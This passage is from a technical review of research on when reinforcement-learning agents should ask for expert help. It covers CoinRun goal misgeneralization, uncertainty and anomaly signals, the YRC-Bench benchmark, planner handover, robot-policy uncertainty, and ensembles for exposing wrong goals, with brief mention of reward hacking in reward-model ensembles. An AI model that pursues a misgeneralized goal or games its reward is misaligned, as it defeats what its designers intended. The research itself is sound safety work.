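The agent would ask for help first in the middle row if its rule used the highest logit, and first in the bottom row if its rule used the highest probability or the entropy.

The thresholds came from the agent's play on ordinary levels. For example, the agent's highest probability falls below its 20th percentile on 20% of ordinary steps. With each of the five rules, the agent earned more than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. No rule was significantly better than the others. Improving on the agent without help is a weak test, because an expert trained on the test levels is likely to improve the agent's play whenever it steps in.

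The signals seem to have changed little when the coin moved. With a threshold that it would cross on 20% of ordinary steps, the agent asked for help on very close to 20% of steps in the test. It would have asked more often if the moved coins had made it less certain overall. The comparison isn't exact, because the expert's actions change where the agent goes.

Policy entropy was also unreliable for detecting new CoinRun levels in an earlier study. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained 40 agents on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. Entropy distinguished new levels from training levels with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.76, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 after only one training update, so the signal became less reliable as the agents learned to play.

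### Deep SVDD on images and on the agent's features

The other methods look for unusual observations. Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector that served as a baseline for RAPT, trains a network $\phi$ to map normal data into as small a sphere as possible. The anomaly score of a new input $x$ is its distance from the centre $c$ of that sphere:

$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert$$

Trinh and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on observations from the agent's play on ordinary levels. One version used the raw images, and the other used the agent's features (the outputs of the second-to-last layer of its policy network). In both versions, the agent asked for help when Deep SVDD's score passed a threshold.

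The version with features did clearly better than the action signals, but the version with raw images did barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out among varied backgrounds, platforms and monsters. A coin in the middle of a level is also just a new combination of familiar parts, since the training images contain plenty of coins and platforms.

### Asking at random

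The random baseline asks for help with the same probability at every step. At equal ask-for-help rates, it did significantly better than the action signals and about as well as Deep SVDD.

The action signals did worse because the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. In training, the coin was beside that wall and the episode ended when the agent reached it, so the agent had little practice at being there without a coin.

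Requests at the wall can use up a lot of help. Armstrong and colleagues give a level's time limit as 1,000 steps. Suppose the agent reaches the wall after 100 steps, stays there for the other 900 and asks for help on 100 of them. Its ask-for-help rate is 10%, but it gets no help on the way to the wall. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps would ask about ten times before reaching the wall, when the expert can still steer it to the coin. Help at the wall may also achieve less, because the expert controls only one step at a time. If the expert moves the agent back towards the coin, the agent may undo the move on the next step.

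The agent asked for help throughout the level when it used Deep SVDD on its features. But Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin, which may be why this method did no better than asking at random.

### Two helper policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two helper policies on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper chooses between the agent's action and the expert's. One helper receives the raw image and the other receives only the agent's features. Neither is practical, because an agent in a new situation can't train on that situation first.

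Both helpers did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. They relied on the expert in different situations:

| Helper's input | Share of steps with help, coin visible | Share of steps with help, coin not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given raw images called on the expert only when a coin was visible. The helper given features tended to call on the expert near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the moved coins were on ledges, so calling for help there was a good strategy even without detecting the coin.

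From this, Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin. During training, moving right was enough to reach the reward, so the agent could succeed without detecting the coin separately. They argue that the features PPO learns leave out parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward, which limits any unsupervised method for asking for help that uses those features. A wider benchmark in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) fits this view, since adding raw observations to a helper's input improved its performance in 15 of 19 environments.

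### Does the agent represent the coin?

The difference between the two helpers is only indirect evidence. They learned to maximize reward, not to detect coins, so the helper with features may have settled on a rule based on ledges because it was easier to learn. That helper also used the expert about half as often when a coin was visible as when none was, so the features contain something that varies with the coin's visibility, although this could just be the surrounding terrain.

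The coin might also be represented in an earlier layer. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent trained on an earlier version of CoinRun, in which the coin is also at the end of the level. The third of the agent's five convolutional layers contained a feature that responded to coins and influenced the value estimate. In one case, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. The shape was next to a wall, so the feature may have been detecting coins beside walls rather than coins in any position.

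It is hard to show that a network has no representation of an object. Hilton and colleagues removed a buzzsaw-detecting feature from their network, and the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.4% to 12.8%. The unedited agent failed on 32.2% when they made the buzzsaws invisible to it, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

An agent can also represent an object and still run past it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in a 5×5 region in the upper right corner. In some mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position.

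They then replaced the activity of those channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at the junction between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent's choice mainly through information about the cheese's position.

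This is a counterexample to the claim that an agent doesn't represent what it ignores, but it doesn't show whether the CoinRun agent represents the coin. The position of the cheese varied a little during training, so tracking it could help the mouse earn reward. The mouse also reached the cheese in about 71% of the 5,000 mazes where it had to choose. In CoinRun, the coin was always beside the wall, so representing it separately was less useful for earning reward.

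### What a direct probe would show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as whether a coin is visible, from the outputs of one layer. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained probes on a Maze agent, using 2,000 mazes with cheese in one position and 2,000 without cheese. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of cheese mazes the probe identifies with the share of its "cheese" predictions that are correct. The score was close to 100% at the main convolutional stages but only 68% at the first fully connected layer, where always predicting "cheese" would score 67%.

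The layer must have contained more information than its low-scoring probe extracted, because a probe on the action logits, which the network computes from that layer, scored 81%. A high score can also be misleading. The probe on the first convolutional layer scored 99.9%, probably because that layer still contains most of the picture.

A good test for the CoinRun agent would train a probe on every layer, using pairs of images that differ only in the coin. If probes can read the coin from the middle layers but not from the second-to-last layer, Deep SVDD might work better on the middle layers. If they can read it from the second-to-last layer, the more likely problem is that the coin has too little effect on the anomaly score. If even well-trained probes failed on the later layers, that would support Trinh and colleagues' explanation. Replacing the network's activity on one image with its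 activity on the other, as Mini and colleagues did, could then show whether any information about the coin affects the agent's actions.

Even if the features lack information about the coin, that cannot fully explain the results. The raw images show the coin, yet Deep SVDD on raw images did no better than asking for help at random. And the helper that used features beat all the unsupervised methods, apparently without detecting the coin. Both helpers had used rewards on the test levels to learn when help was worth having, and none of the unsupervised methods had that information.

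### Agents trained in other ways

An agent that trains with the coin in varied places has to detect the coin to find it, so its features should represent the coin. The agent also needs less help. But this solution requires the designers to know in advance that the coin might move.

Another approach is to search automatically for levels that expose a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that favour training levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far below the best possible return. In grid worlds, agents trained with these methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than agents trained on randomly generated levels, although the methods did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. A CoinRun level with a moved coin has high regret for an agent that only runs right, so such a method would tend to select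 it. However, the level generator would have to move the coin in some levels, which the ordinary CoinRun generator never does.

Earlier training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most were trained in two stages, usually with a different object in each. After the second stage, they were still drawn to features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. An agent that learned to collect coins placed anywhere in a level before training on ordinary CoinRun levels might likewise keep responding to coins, but Brown and Young did not test CoinRun.

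### One policy, not an ensemble

Trinh and colleagues tested only signals from a single trained policy, none of which measures disagreement. Their results therefore do not show how well an ensemble would detect a moved coin.

OATML (2019), a machine learning group at Oxford, trained an ensemble of five agents on CoinRun to study dangers such as falling into lava. Averaging the agents did little to prevent these accidents, but their separate value estimates contained useful information about uncertainty. No published study appears to have tested ensemble disagreement on levels with moved coins.

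The outcome would depend on whether different training runs lead to different goals. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, among more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of Maze, changing only the random seed could change whether an agent preferred colour or shape. An ensemble of such agents might disagree about which object to approach. But Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents made the same mistake across several seeds, so an ensemble of them might disagree only at the wall.

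## Handing over to an expert or a planner in unseen tasks

Trinh and colleagues compared signals across a range of ask-for-help rates, so they did not have to choose one threshold. But designers of an agent in use must fix its rule for when to ask for help before it meets the new tasks. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *YRC-Bench* (YRC stands for "yield and request control"), a benchmark for finding such rules.

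The benchmark pairs a novice that has mastered the training tasks with an expert that is good at the test tasks. At each step, a coordination rule chooses which of them acts, so it determines both when help begins and when it ends. The rule can use the observation and the novice's internal features and action probabilities, but nothing from inside the expert. The rule's designers have only the novice and the training tasks, so they cannot try the rule with the expert or on a test task.

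The work first appeared in February 2025 as *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. YRC-0 is the journal version's name for this setting, in which there is no expert during training.

### The price of help

The benchmark charges for each step on which the expert acts. The reward on such a step is

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar R$$

Here $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for using the expert. When $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always uses the expert gets about zero reward.

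Users will value the expert's time differently, so Danesh and colleagues measure the average return at six prices and use the area under the resulting curve as the score. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, which makes $\bar R$ 0.2, and the novice earns 4 points alone. Here are four possible rules, with the area taken over all prices from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Steps with help | Return at $\alpha = 0$ | Return at $\alpha = 1$ | Area |
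|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always ask | 50 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask at the right moments | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Ask at the wrong moments | 25 | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |

In principle, the agent should ask whenever

$$\Delta(s) > \alpha \bar R$$

where $\Delta(s)$ is how much the expected future return would rise if the expert chose this action instead of the novice. An agent that has never worked with the expert cannot estimate $\Delta(s)$ directly. It has to use a substitute, such as its own confidence, and someone has to decide how low the confidence should fall before the agent asks.

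### Tuning a threshold with a weakened novice

Danesh and colleagues choose the threshold by simulating the test with what is available in training:

| Role | In the test | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Test tasks | Training tasks |
| Expert | Real expert | Novice |
| Agent that may need help | Novice | Weakened novice |

The novice can play the expert because it is good at the training tasks. For the grid worlds and video games, the weakened novice gets half the usual training. For the robot tasks, it learns from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The procedure is then as follows:

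1. Let the weakened novice play 64 episodes of the training tasks and record its confidence at each step.
2. Take the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of these values as candidate thresholds.
3. Try each threshold in the simulation, with the ordinary novice taking over whenever confidence falls below it.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest average reward, and use it for the ordinary novice in the test.

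Ideally, the weakened novice should do as badly on the training tasks as the ordinary novice will do in the test. Matching the two exactly would have taken too much computation, so Danesh and colleagues only required the weakened novice's return to be at most five times the ordinary novice's test return and at most half its training return. If the ordinary novice averages 10 points in training and 2 in the test, a weakened novice that averages 5 on the training tasks is acceptable.

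Checking these conditions requires one number from the test tasks, the novice's average return. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict test performance without knowing something about how the test differs from training. They dropped environments that failed the conditions, and report that the simulation worked poorly in many of them.

Undertraining may also weaken an agent differently than novelty does. A threshold that catches the mistakes of a half-trained agent, which is likely to be unsure in many places, could miss those of a fully trained agent, which can be confidently wrong on a new level.

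The simulation cannot reproduce failures caused by a wrong goal. Suppose the novice has learned to run right in CoinRun instead of looking for the coin. On ordinary levels, a weakened novice will hit more obstacles, but running right still leads to the coin. The stand-in expert is the novice itself, so it has the same wrong goal. Tuning would therefore favour asking for help near obstacles, and nothing in the simulation would reward asking near a coin. The benchmark's CoinRun test makes the levels harder and does not examine this problem.

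### Results in 19 environments

The benchmark has three grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test grids are larger than the training grids, the Procgen novices train on easy levels and are tested on hard ones, and the robot arm is tested on new shapes and colours. The experts are PPO agents trained on the test tasks, except for the robot arm, where they are handwritten programs.

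Danesh and colleagues evaluated more than 2,600 coordination rules from 23 methods. Three methods need no tuning: always ask, never ask, and toss a fair coin at every step. Another asks at random with a tuned probability. Five use confidence scores based on the novice's logits, such as the gap between its two highest action probabilities. The rest use either Deep SVDD (the anomaly detector from the CoinRun help study) or a helper trained by RL, each with various inputs. The RL helper trains on the test tasks with the real expert, so it serves only as an upper bound.

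No method came first in more than three environments. This is weak evidence that different environments suit different methods. Even if the 16 methods other than the RL helpers were equally good and ranked at random in each of the 19 environments, the one with the most first places would most likely have three.

Asking for help at random did better than more sophisticated methods in several environments, as it had against the action signals in CoinRun. If a signal does no better than random requests with the same amount of help, it does not identify when help is most useful.

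Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly Procgen games and robot tasks. In the CoinRun help study, however, Deep SVDD on the agent's features had beaten the action signals. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple scores are often enough when a change mainly affects what the agent does rather than how the environment looks. But they ran Deep SVDD with a software library's default settings. Their appendix also describes the agent as asking for help when the anomaly score is low, the opposite of the main text. This may be a writing mistake, but the same mistake in the code would make the comparison meaningless.

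To find the weak point, Danesh and colleagues split each method into a part that proposes rules and a part that selects one, then replaced each part with a version that had access to the test. Selecting with the real expert and test tasks made little difference except in BossFight and CoinRun. So in the environments they kept, the weakened novice was usually good enough to choose among the candidate rules.

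Replacing the proposed rules with those of the RL helper gave substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on one number is too simple a rule. But the RL helper has also practised on the test tasks with the expert, in addition to being able to learn a more complex rule. Training the same helper in the simulation with the weakened novice would separate the effects of these two advantages, and the benchmark's software allows this.

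The RL helper benefited most clearly from raw observations in the Procgen games and robot tasks. It benefited less in the grid worlds, where the novice's features already contain most of what matters. The simpler methods came close to the RL helper in two grid worlds and in Climber, but never on the robot tasks. When the arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best simpler method scored 0.73, while the worst RL helper scored 0.83.

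### PACT: pausing for a plan

The helper can also be a planner. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) combined a PPO agent with a small language model in a system called PACT (Plan, Align, Commit, Think). They tested it in FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The context is the map, and the PPO agent trained on 100 maps that did not appear in the test.

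PACT measures epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. If $p_i$ is the action distribution from the network's $i$-th pass over the same observation and $\bar p$ is the average, the uncertainty is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

$U$ is the mutual information used to measure an ensemble's disagreement, with dropout passes in place of members. With natural logarithms, $U$ would reach the threshold of 0.1 if half the passes assigned probability 0.72 to left and 0.28 to right, and the other half did the reverse.

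PACT works as follows:

1. **Plan.** From the start of the episode, the language model works on a plan while the PPO agent acts. It proposes one move at a time, and a handwritten simulator shows it the result.
2. **Check.** The system tests the plan for impossible moves and holes, and checks that it reaches the goal. The language model has to revise a plan that fails.
3. **Pause if unsure.** If $U$ rises above 0.1 before a plan is ready, the agent stops and waits. If the wait exceeds a time limit, the PPO agent continues.
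4. **Align and commit.** The language model guides the agent from its current position to a point on the plan. The agent then follows the plan without consulting the PPO policy, and replans if something unexpected happens.

Gavenski and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, slightly above the agent's average uncertainty of about 0.09 on a separate set of maps. They did not use the test maps or measure the planner's success to choose it. They interpret 0.09 as the normal level for familiar observations, but the agent had not trained on those maps either. A value above 0.1 therefore means that the agent is more uncertain than it usually is on a new map, not necessarily that the observation is unfamiliar.

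The average rewards below appear to be success rates:

| Method | 6×6 | 6×6, slippery | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| PPO agent alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| SayCan (language model proposes each step) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| ASK (language model advises when the agent is unsure) | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

On the slippery lake, SayCan and PACT relied on the language model for almost the same share of actions (59.7% and 58.4%), but PACT did much better. Gavenski and colleagues attribute the difference to PACT's commitment to a checked plan. PACT replanned 2.85 times per episode on the slippery lake, compared with 1.06 on the 8×8 maps.

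ASK is the closest test of using an uncertainty signal to call for help, and it did slightly worse than the PPO agent alone on all three lakes. Gavenski and colleagues describe its score of 0.74 on the 8×8 maps as evidence that selective requests help, but the PPO agent scored 0.79 without any. The likely reason is that the language model was a worse player than the agent it was advising. $\Delta(s)$ in the rule above was therefore often negative, and changing the uncertainty threshold would not make the model's bad advice useful.

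PACT's results are less informative about its trigger. A finished plan takes over even when the PPO agent is confident, so much of the gain could come from planning in the background. Comparing PACT with versions that never pause, or pause at random, would show what the uncertainty estimate adds. The planner also has a complete map and a handwritten simulator, so on the lakes that aren't slippery, an ordinary search algorithm with the same information would find a safe route whenever one exists. PACT shows that checking and committing to plans can make a weak language model useful, but in a setting where checking is unusually easy.

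### Adding an uncertainty estimate to a trained robot policy

A vision-language-action policy controls a robot using camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position. It usually learns by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Training a second policy to measure disagreement takes a lot of compute, so in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) estimated uncertainty from the internal features of a single trained policy.

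Their method stores the policy's features for observations from its training demonstrations, then measures how well they cover a new observation. The similarity of two observations is 1 if their rescaled features are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Let the vector $\mathbf{k}$ list the new observation's similarity to each stored one. The uncertainty is the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for predicting a function from nearby examples:

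$$u = 1 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarities among the stored observations, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If there is only one stored observation, its similarity to the new one is $k$, and $\lambda$ is close to zero, the uncertainty is approximately $1 - k^2$. A new observation with similarity 0.9 gets an uncertainty of 0.19, and one with similarity 0.1 gets 0.99. The formula doesn't use actions or outcomes, so it needs no further training and leaves the policy unchanged.

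Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA, a small policy of this type, using the ten simulated household tasks in LIBERO-10. KV-CTX uses features from the vision-language part of the network, and KV-DEC uses features from the part that produces actions. The main competing method was velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares how two separately trained policies turn random noise into a sequence of actions.

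For detecting altered inputs, the single-policy estimates were at least as good as the ensemble on average. These are average AUROCs:

| Score | 17 changes to the starting observation | 12 changes during a task |
|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| KV-CTX | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| VFD, two policies | 0.80 | 0.76 |

All three scores detected reworded instructions and a blacked-out wrist camera almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on mild image noise, with AUROCs of 0.58 or 0.59. When the robot's reported position was wrong by 3 cm, KV-CTX missed the error completely and the other two had AUROCs of only 0.62. A separate estimate based only on the robot's state detected the error every time, so a small change in one input can go undetected by a score for the whole observation.

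Estimates that read only one input, before the network combines them, miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs. Keller and colleagues gave the robot an instruction from another training task, whose objects were absent from the scene, so the instruction and the images were each familiar but did not match. The single-input estimates had AUROCs of 0.50, which is chance level, while KV-DEC had 1.00 and VFD had 0.97.

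### Referring tasks to a stronger policy

To test whether these scores show where help is useful, Keller and colleagues handed the most uncertain starting situations to a supervisor, a policy trained on more demonstrations. Let $p_i$ be the original policy's success rate in situation $i$ and $s_i$ the supervisor's. Let $\bar p$ be the original policy's average success rate over all $n$ situations. If the supervisor takes over in the set $R_q$, the fraction $q$ of situations with the highest uncertainty, the combined success rate is

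$$A(q) = \bar p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R_q}(s_i - p_i)$$

The gain $s_i - p_i$ plays the same role as $\Delta(s)$, but for a whole task instead of one step. The referral score averages over all values of $q$ and is 0 for referring at random and 1 for the best order in hindsight. The middle column below averages results from before and after the policy received extra demonstrations, while the right-hand column uses only the later policy:

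| Ranking | All tasks together | Within each task |
|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| KV-CTX | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| VFD, two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Entropy of the policy's actions | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Entropy of the language model's tokens | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 |

Counting demonstrations worked as well as any uncertainty score across all tasks. Initially, the policy had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven, so a score could do well just by recognizing which tasks were new. Recognizing new tasks is still useful in practice, where a demonstration count may not be available, but it does little to predict which attempts at a familiar task will fail.

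The within-task results were poor partly because outcomes varied so much. For the later policy, 44% of the variation in success was between repeated attempts from identical starting situations. Even ranking situations by the supervisor's gain in one attempt scored only 0.27 when Keller and colleagues checked it against other attempts.

They therefore created clearer differences within each task by changing the inputs, and trained a new supervisor on these changes. The within-task score rose to 0.46 for KV-DEC and 0.40 for both KV-CTX and VFD. Only a few kinds of change accounted for the benefit. When the wrist camera was blacked out, the original policy never succeeded, while the supervisor succeeded half the time. When the target object was partly hidden, referral made things worse because the supervisor's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original policy's. The supervisor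 was trained on the same kinds of change used in the test, so the experiment does not show how useful referral would be for an unexpected problem.

Keller and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 between how easily the scores detected a change and how much the change reduced the success rate, but there were large exceptions. Some changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Some scene changes reduced the success rate by about 40 points but were only moderately detectable.

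KV-CTX's clearest advantage over ensembles is that it takes less computation. Scoring 500 starting situations on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with KV-CTX, 8.9 with KV-DEC and 38.8 with VFD, which also needs a second trained policy. The scores were about equally useful for choosing which new demonstrations to request. After 75 requests, the policy's success rate was 66% with KV-CTX, 62% with VFD and 55% with random requests.

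### Ranking, calibration and timing

Keller and colleagues hand over a fixed share of situations, so they need uncertainty scores only to rank them, and multiplying every score by ten would not change the referrals. PACT pauses when the score exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so it needs a score whose scale stays the same from map to map. If its scores were ten times as large, their average would rise from 0.09 to 0.9 and PACT would pause almost everywhere. The scale must also carry over between networks, because Gavenski and colleagues use one threshold for both lake sizes and the larger map requires a network with more inputs. The thresholds in YRC-Bench have to carry over from the weakened novice to the ordinary one.

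None of these scores is calibrated in the strict sense that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of failure. Keller and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the correlation between a task's average uncertainty and the policy's success rate on it. By that measure, KV-CTX scored 0.77, VFD 0.75 and action entropy 0.43, but the number of demonstrations scored 0.82. Even a perfect estimate of the agent's chance of failure wouldn't be enough to decide whether to ask an expert, because the decision also depends on the expert's chance of failure. If both would fail 60% of the time, asking gains nothing, whereas lowering a 30% failure rate to 5% could be well worth it.

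Timing matters when the agent can ask for help partway through a task. Keller and colleagues' referrals happen before the robot moves, so the score only has to be ready at the start. In FrozenLake, the warning has to come before the agent steps into a hole. The agent can then wait safely for a plan because the lake doesn't change while it thinks, whereas a robot that is losing its balance can't safely wait.

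The robot experiments don't show how soon after a change the estimates can detect it. Keller and colleagues compared the 50 steps after each change with the same steps of a normal run, and both single-policy estimates had an average AUROC of about 0.80. A signal that was no better than chance for the first 20 steps and perfect for the remaining 30 would also score 0.80. If the robot dropped a glass at step 10, that signal would come too late.

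## Learning several candidate goals in CoinRun

An ensemble of CoinRun agents can reveal a wrong goal only if some of its members have learned to reach the coin and others to run right. Both goals earn the same reward on ordinary levels, but neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that works (simplicity bias). Every member has this bias, so if running right is easier to learn, they may all learn it.

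### How often an ensemble would split

Suppose each member learns "reach the coin" with probability $p$ and "go right" otherwise. If the members are independent, an ensemble of $N$ contains both goals with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$$

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured $p$ for CoinRun. The average $p$ is 5% in both rows. The second row assumes that $p$ depends on the network design, so that each member has a 50% chance of learning to reach the coin with one design in ten and no chance with the other nine.

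| Members' goals | 4 members | 10 members | 59 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| Dependent on a shared design | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Enlarging an ensemble barely helps when its members share a bias, because more copies of a design that always learns the same goal add no variety.

An ensemble whose members learn different goals can also be hard to use. If one member in ten has learned to pursue the coin and the other nine have learned to go right, a majority vote still sends the agent right. Disagreement is then at most 0.33 nats, and it appears only when the two goals require different actions, which they don't while the coin is still ahead and all ten members run right.

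Shared biases affect ensembles of reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that perform about equally well on familiar data. Models that start from the same pretrained network agree more often and overrate the same answers. Starting from different pretrained networks helps, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that all members still share some failures.

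### Goals learned in different runs

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

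The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. The reward did not favor either of these two channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel went to the green line, while those relying on the red channel went to the gem.

How often an ensemble splits therefore depends on the test. If half of all runs prefer each object, an ensemble of four will split about 88% of the time. But of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, an ensemble of ten would include such an agent about 2% of the time.

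The study also weakens an earlier result from Langosco and colleagues, who found that their mouse consistently went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. In their mazes, shrinking the image for the network made the line disappear in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth, so the mouse may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

Brown and Young asked whether the training history could predict the learned goal. Besides the 108 agents in their main analysis, they trained 190 with an extra object in the maze that had no effect on reward. They tested all 298 agents on every pair of 24 objects, a total of 276 environments with 100 episodes each. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it preferred in about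 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Their prediction method, latent policy gradients, gives each object a value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $\phi$ marks the object's colour and shape, and $w$ is a list of ten numbers that changes during simulated training. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

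$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

The 1 represents reaching neither object. With the published values, an agent trained to reach a red cross and then given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring should reach the cross first in about 58% of episodes, the ring in 9% and neither in 33%. Shape generally mattered more than colour in these mazes, and the cross mattered most.

Across all the agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version that ignored everything before the last stage of training was correct in 77%. Learned goals can therefore be fairly predictable, at least in small mazes. But Brown and Young fitted the method to agents' choices in tests that separated the possible goals, so a designer would need similar tests to use it.

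Brown and Young also trained only one agent per training history, so their results do not show how often identical training leads to different goals. The results do suggest that an ensemble's goals might vary more if its members had different training histories as well as different seeds, but Brown and Young did not test this.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Designers can also train the members to differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, did this for classifiers. Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds then fit the labels equally well. The method, DivDis, looks for both:

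1. Train a network with several output heads, each of which has to predict the training labels.
2. Collect unlabelled images from the new setting, where some cows stand on sand. On these images, penalize the mutual information between the heads' predictions.
3. Ask for the correct labels of a few images on which the heads disagree most, and keep the most accurate head.

The training loss for heads $f_1, f_2, \dots$ is

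$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{MI}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\hat y_i) \,\|\, p(y)\right)$$

$L$ is the error on the labelled images. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, which prevents any head from making the same prediction for every image.

Simply rewarding disagreement would not be enough. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled images:

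| What the two heads use | Same answer | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Background and background | 100% | 0.69 |
| Background and the reverse of background | 0% | 0.69 |
| Background and animal | 50% | 0 |

A head that always reverses the other's answer disagrees completely but uses the same feature. Penalizing mutual information favours heads that use different features.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, probably because both networks relied on the background. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%.

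*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) found that such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis did best when the misleading feature gave the right answer for half of the unlabelled images, while a similar method, D-BAT, did best when the feature was always wrong. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. If the misleading feature is right for every unlabelled image, disagreement on those images cannot separate the two rules.

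The choice of network also mattered, and scores were 10 to 20 points lower with the second-best one. Adding heads did not make up for this. On the bird photographs, DivDis with the second-best network scored 49% using two heads and 48% using five.

One reason is that there are far too many possible rules to cover. Fifty images with two possible labels each can be labelled in about $10^{15}$ ways. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for $n$ unlabelled images, there are sets of $2n-1$ rules in which every pair disagrees on at least half the images but no rule is right on more than half. Disagreement is therefore useful only if the network also tends to learn the kind of rule the designer wants.

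### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to goals, using an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE learns several reward functions instead of several classifiers. It is proprietary, and the paper describes what goes into it and what comes out but not how it finds the candidates. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train on ordinary levels and record which situations earned a reward. Each record contains the last two images, which show how the agent is moving, and a marker for its action.
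2. Explore 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by moving right, and save the first 50 time steps of each. The agent receives no reward information here.
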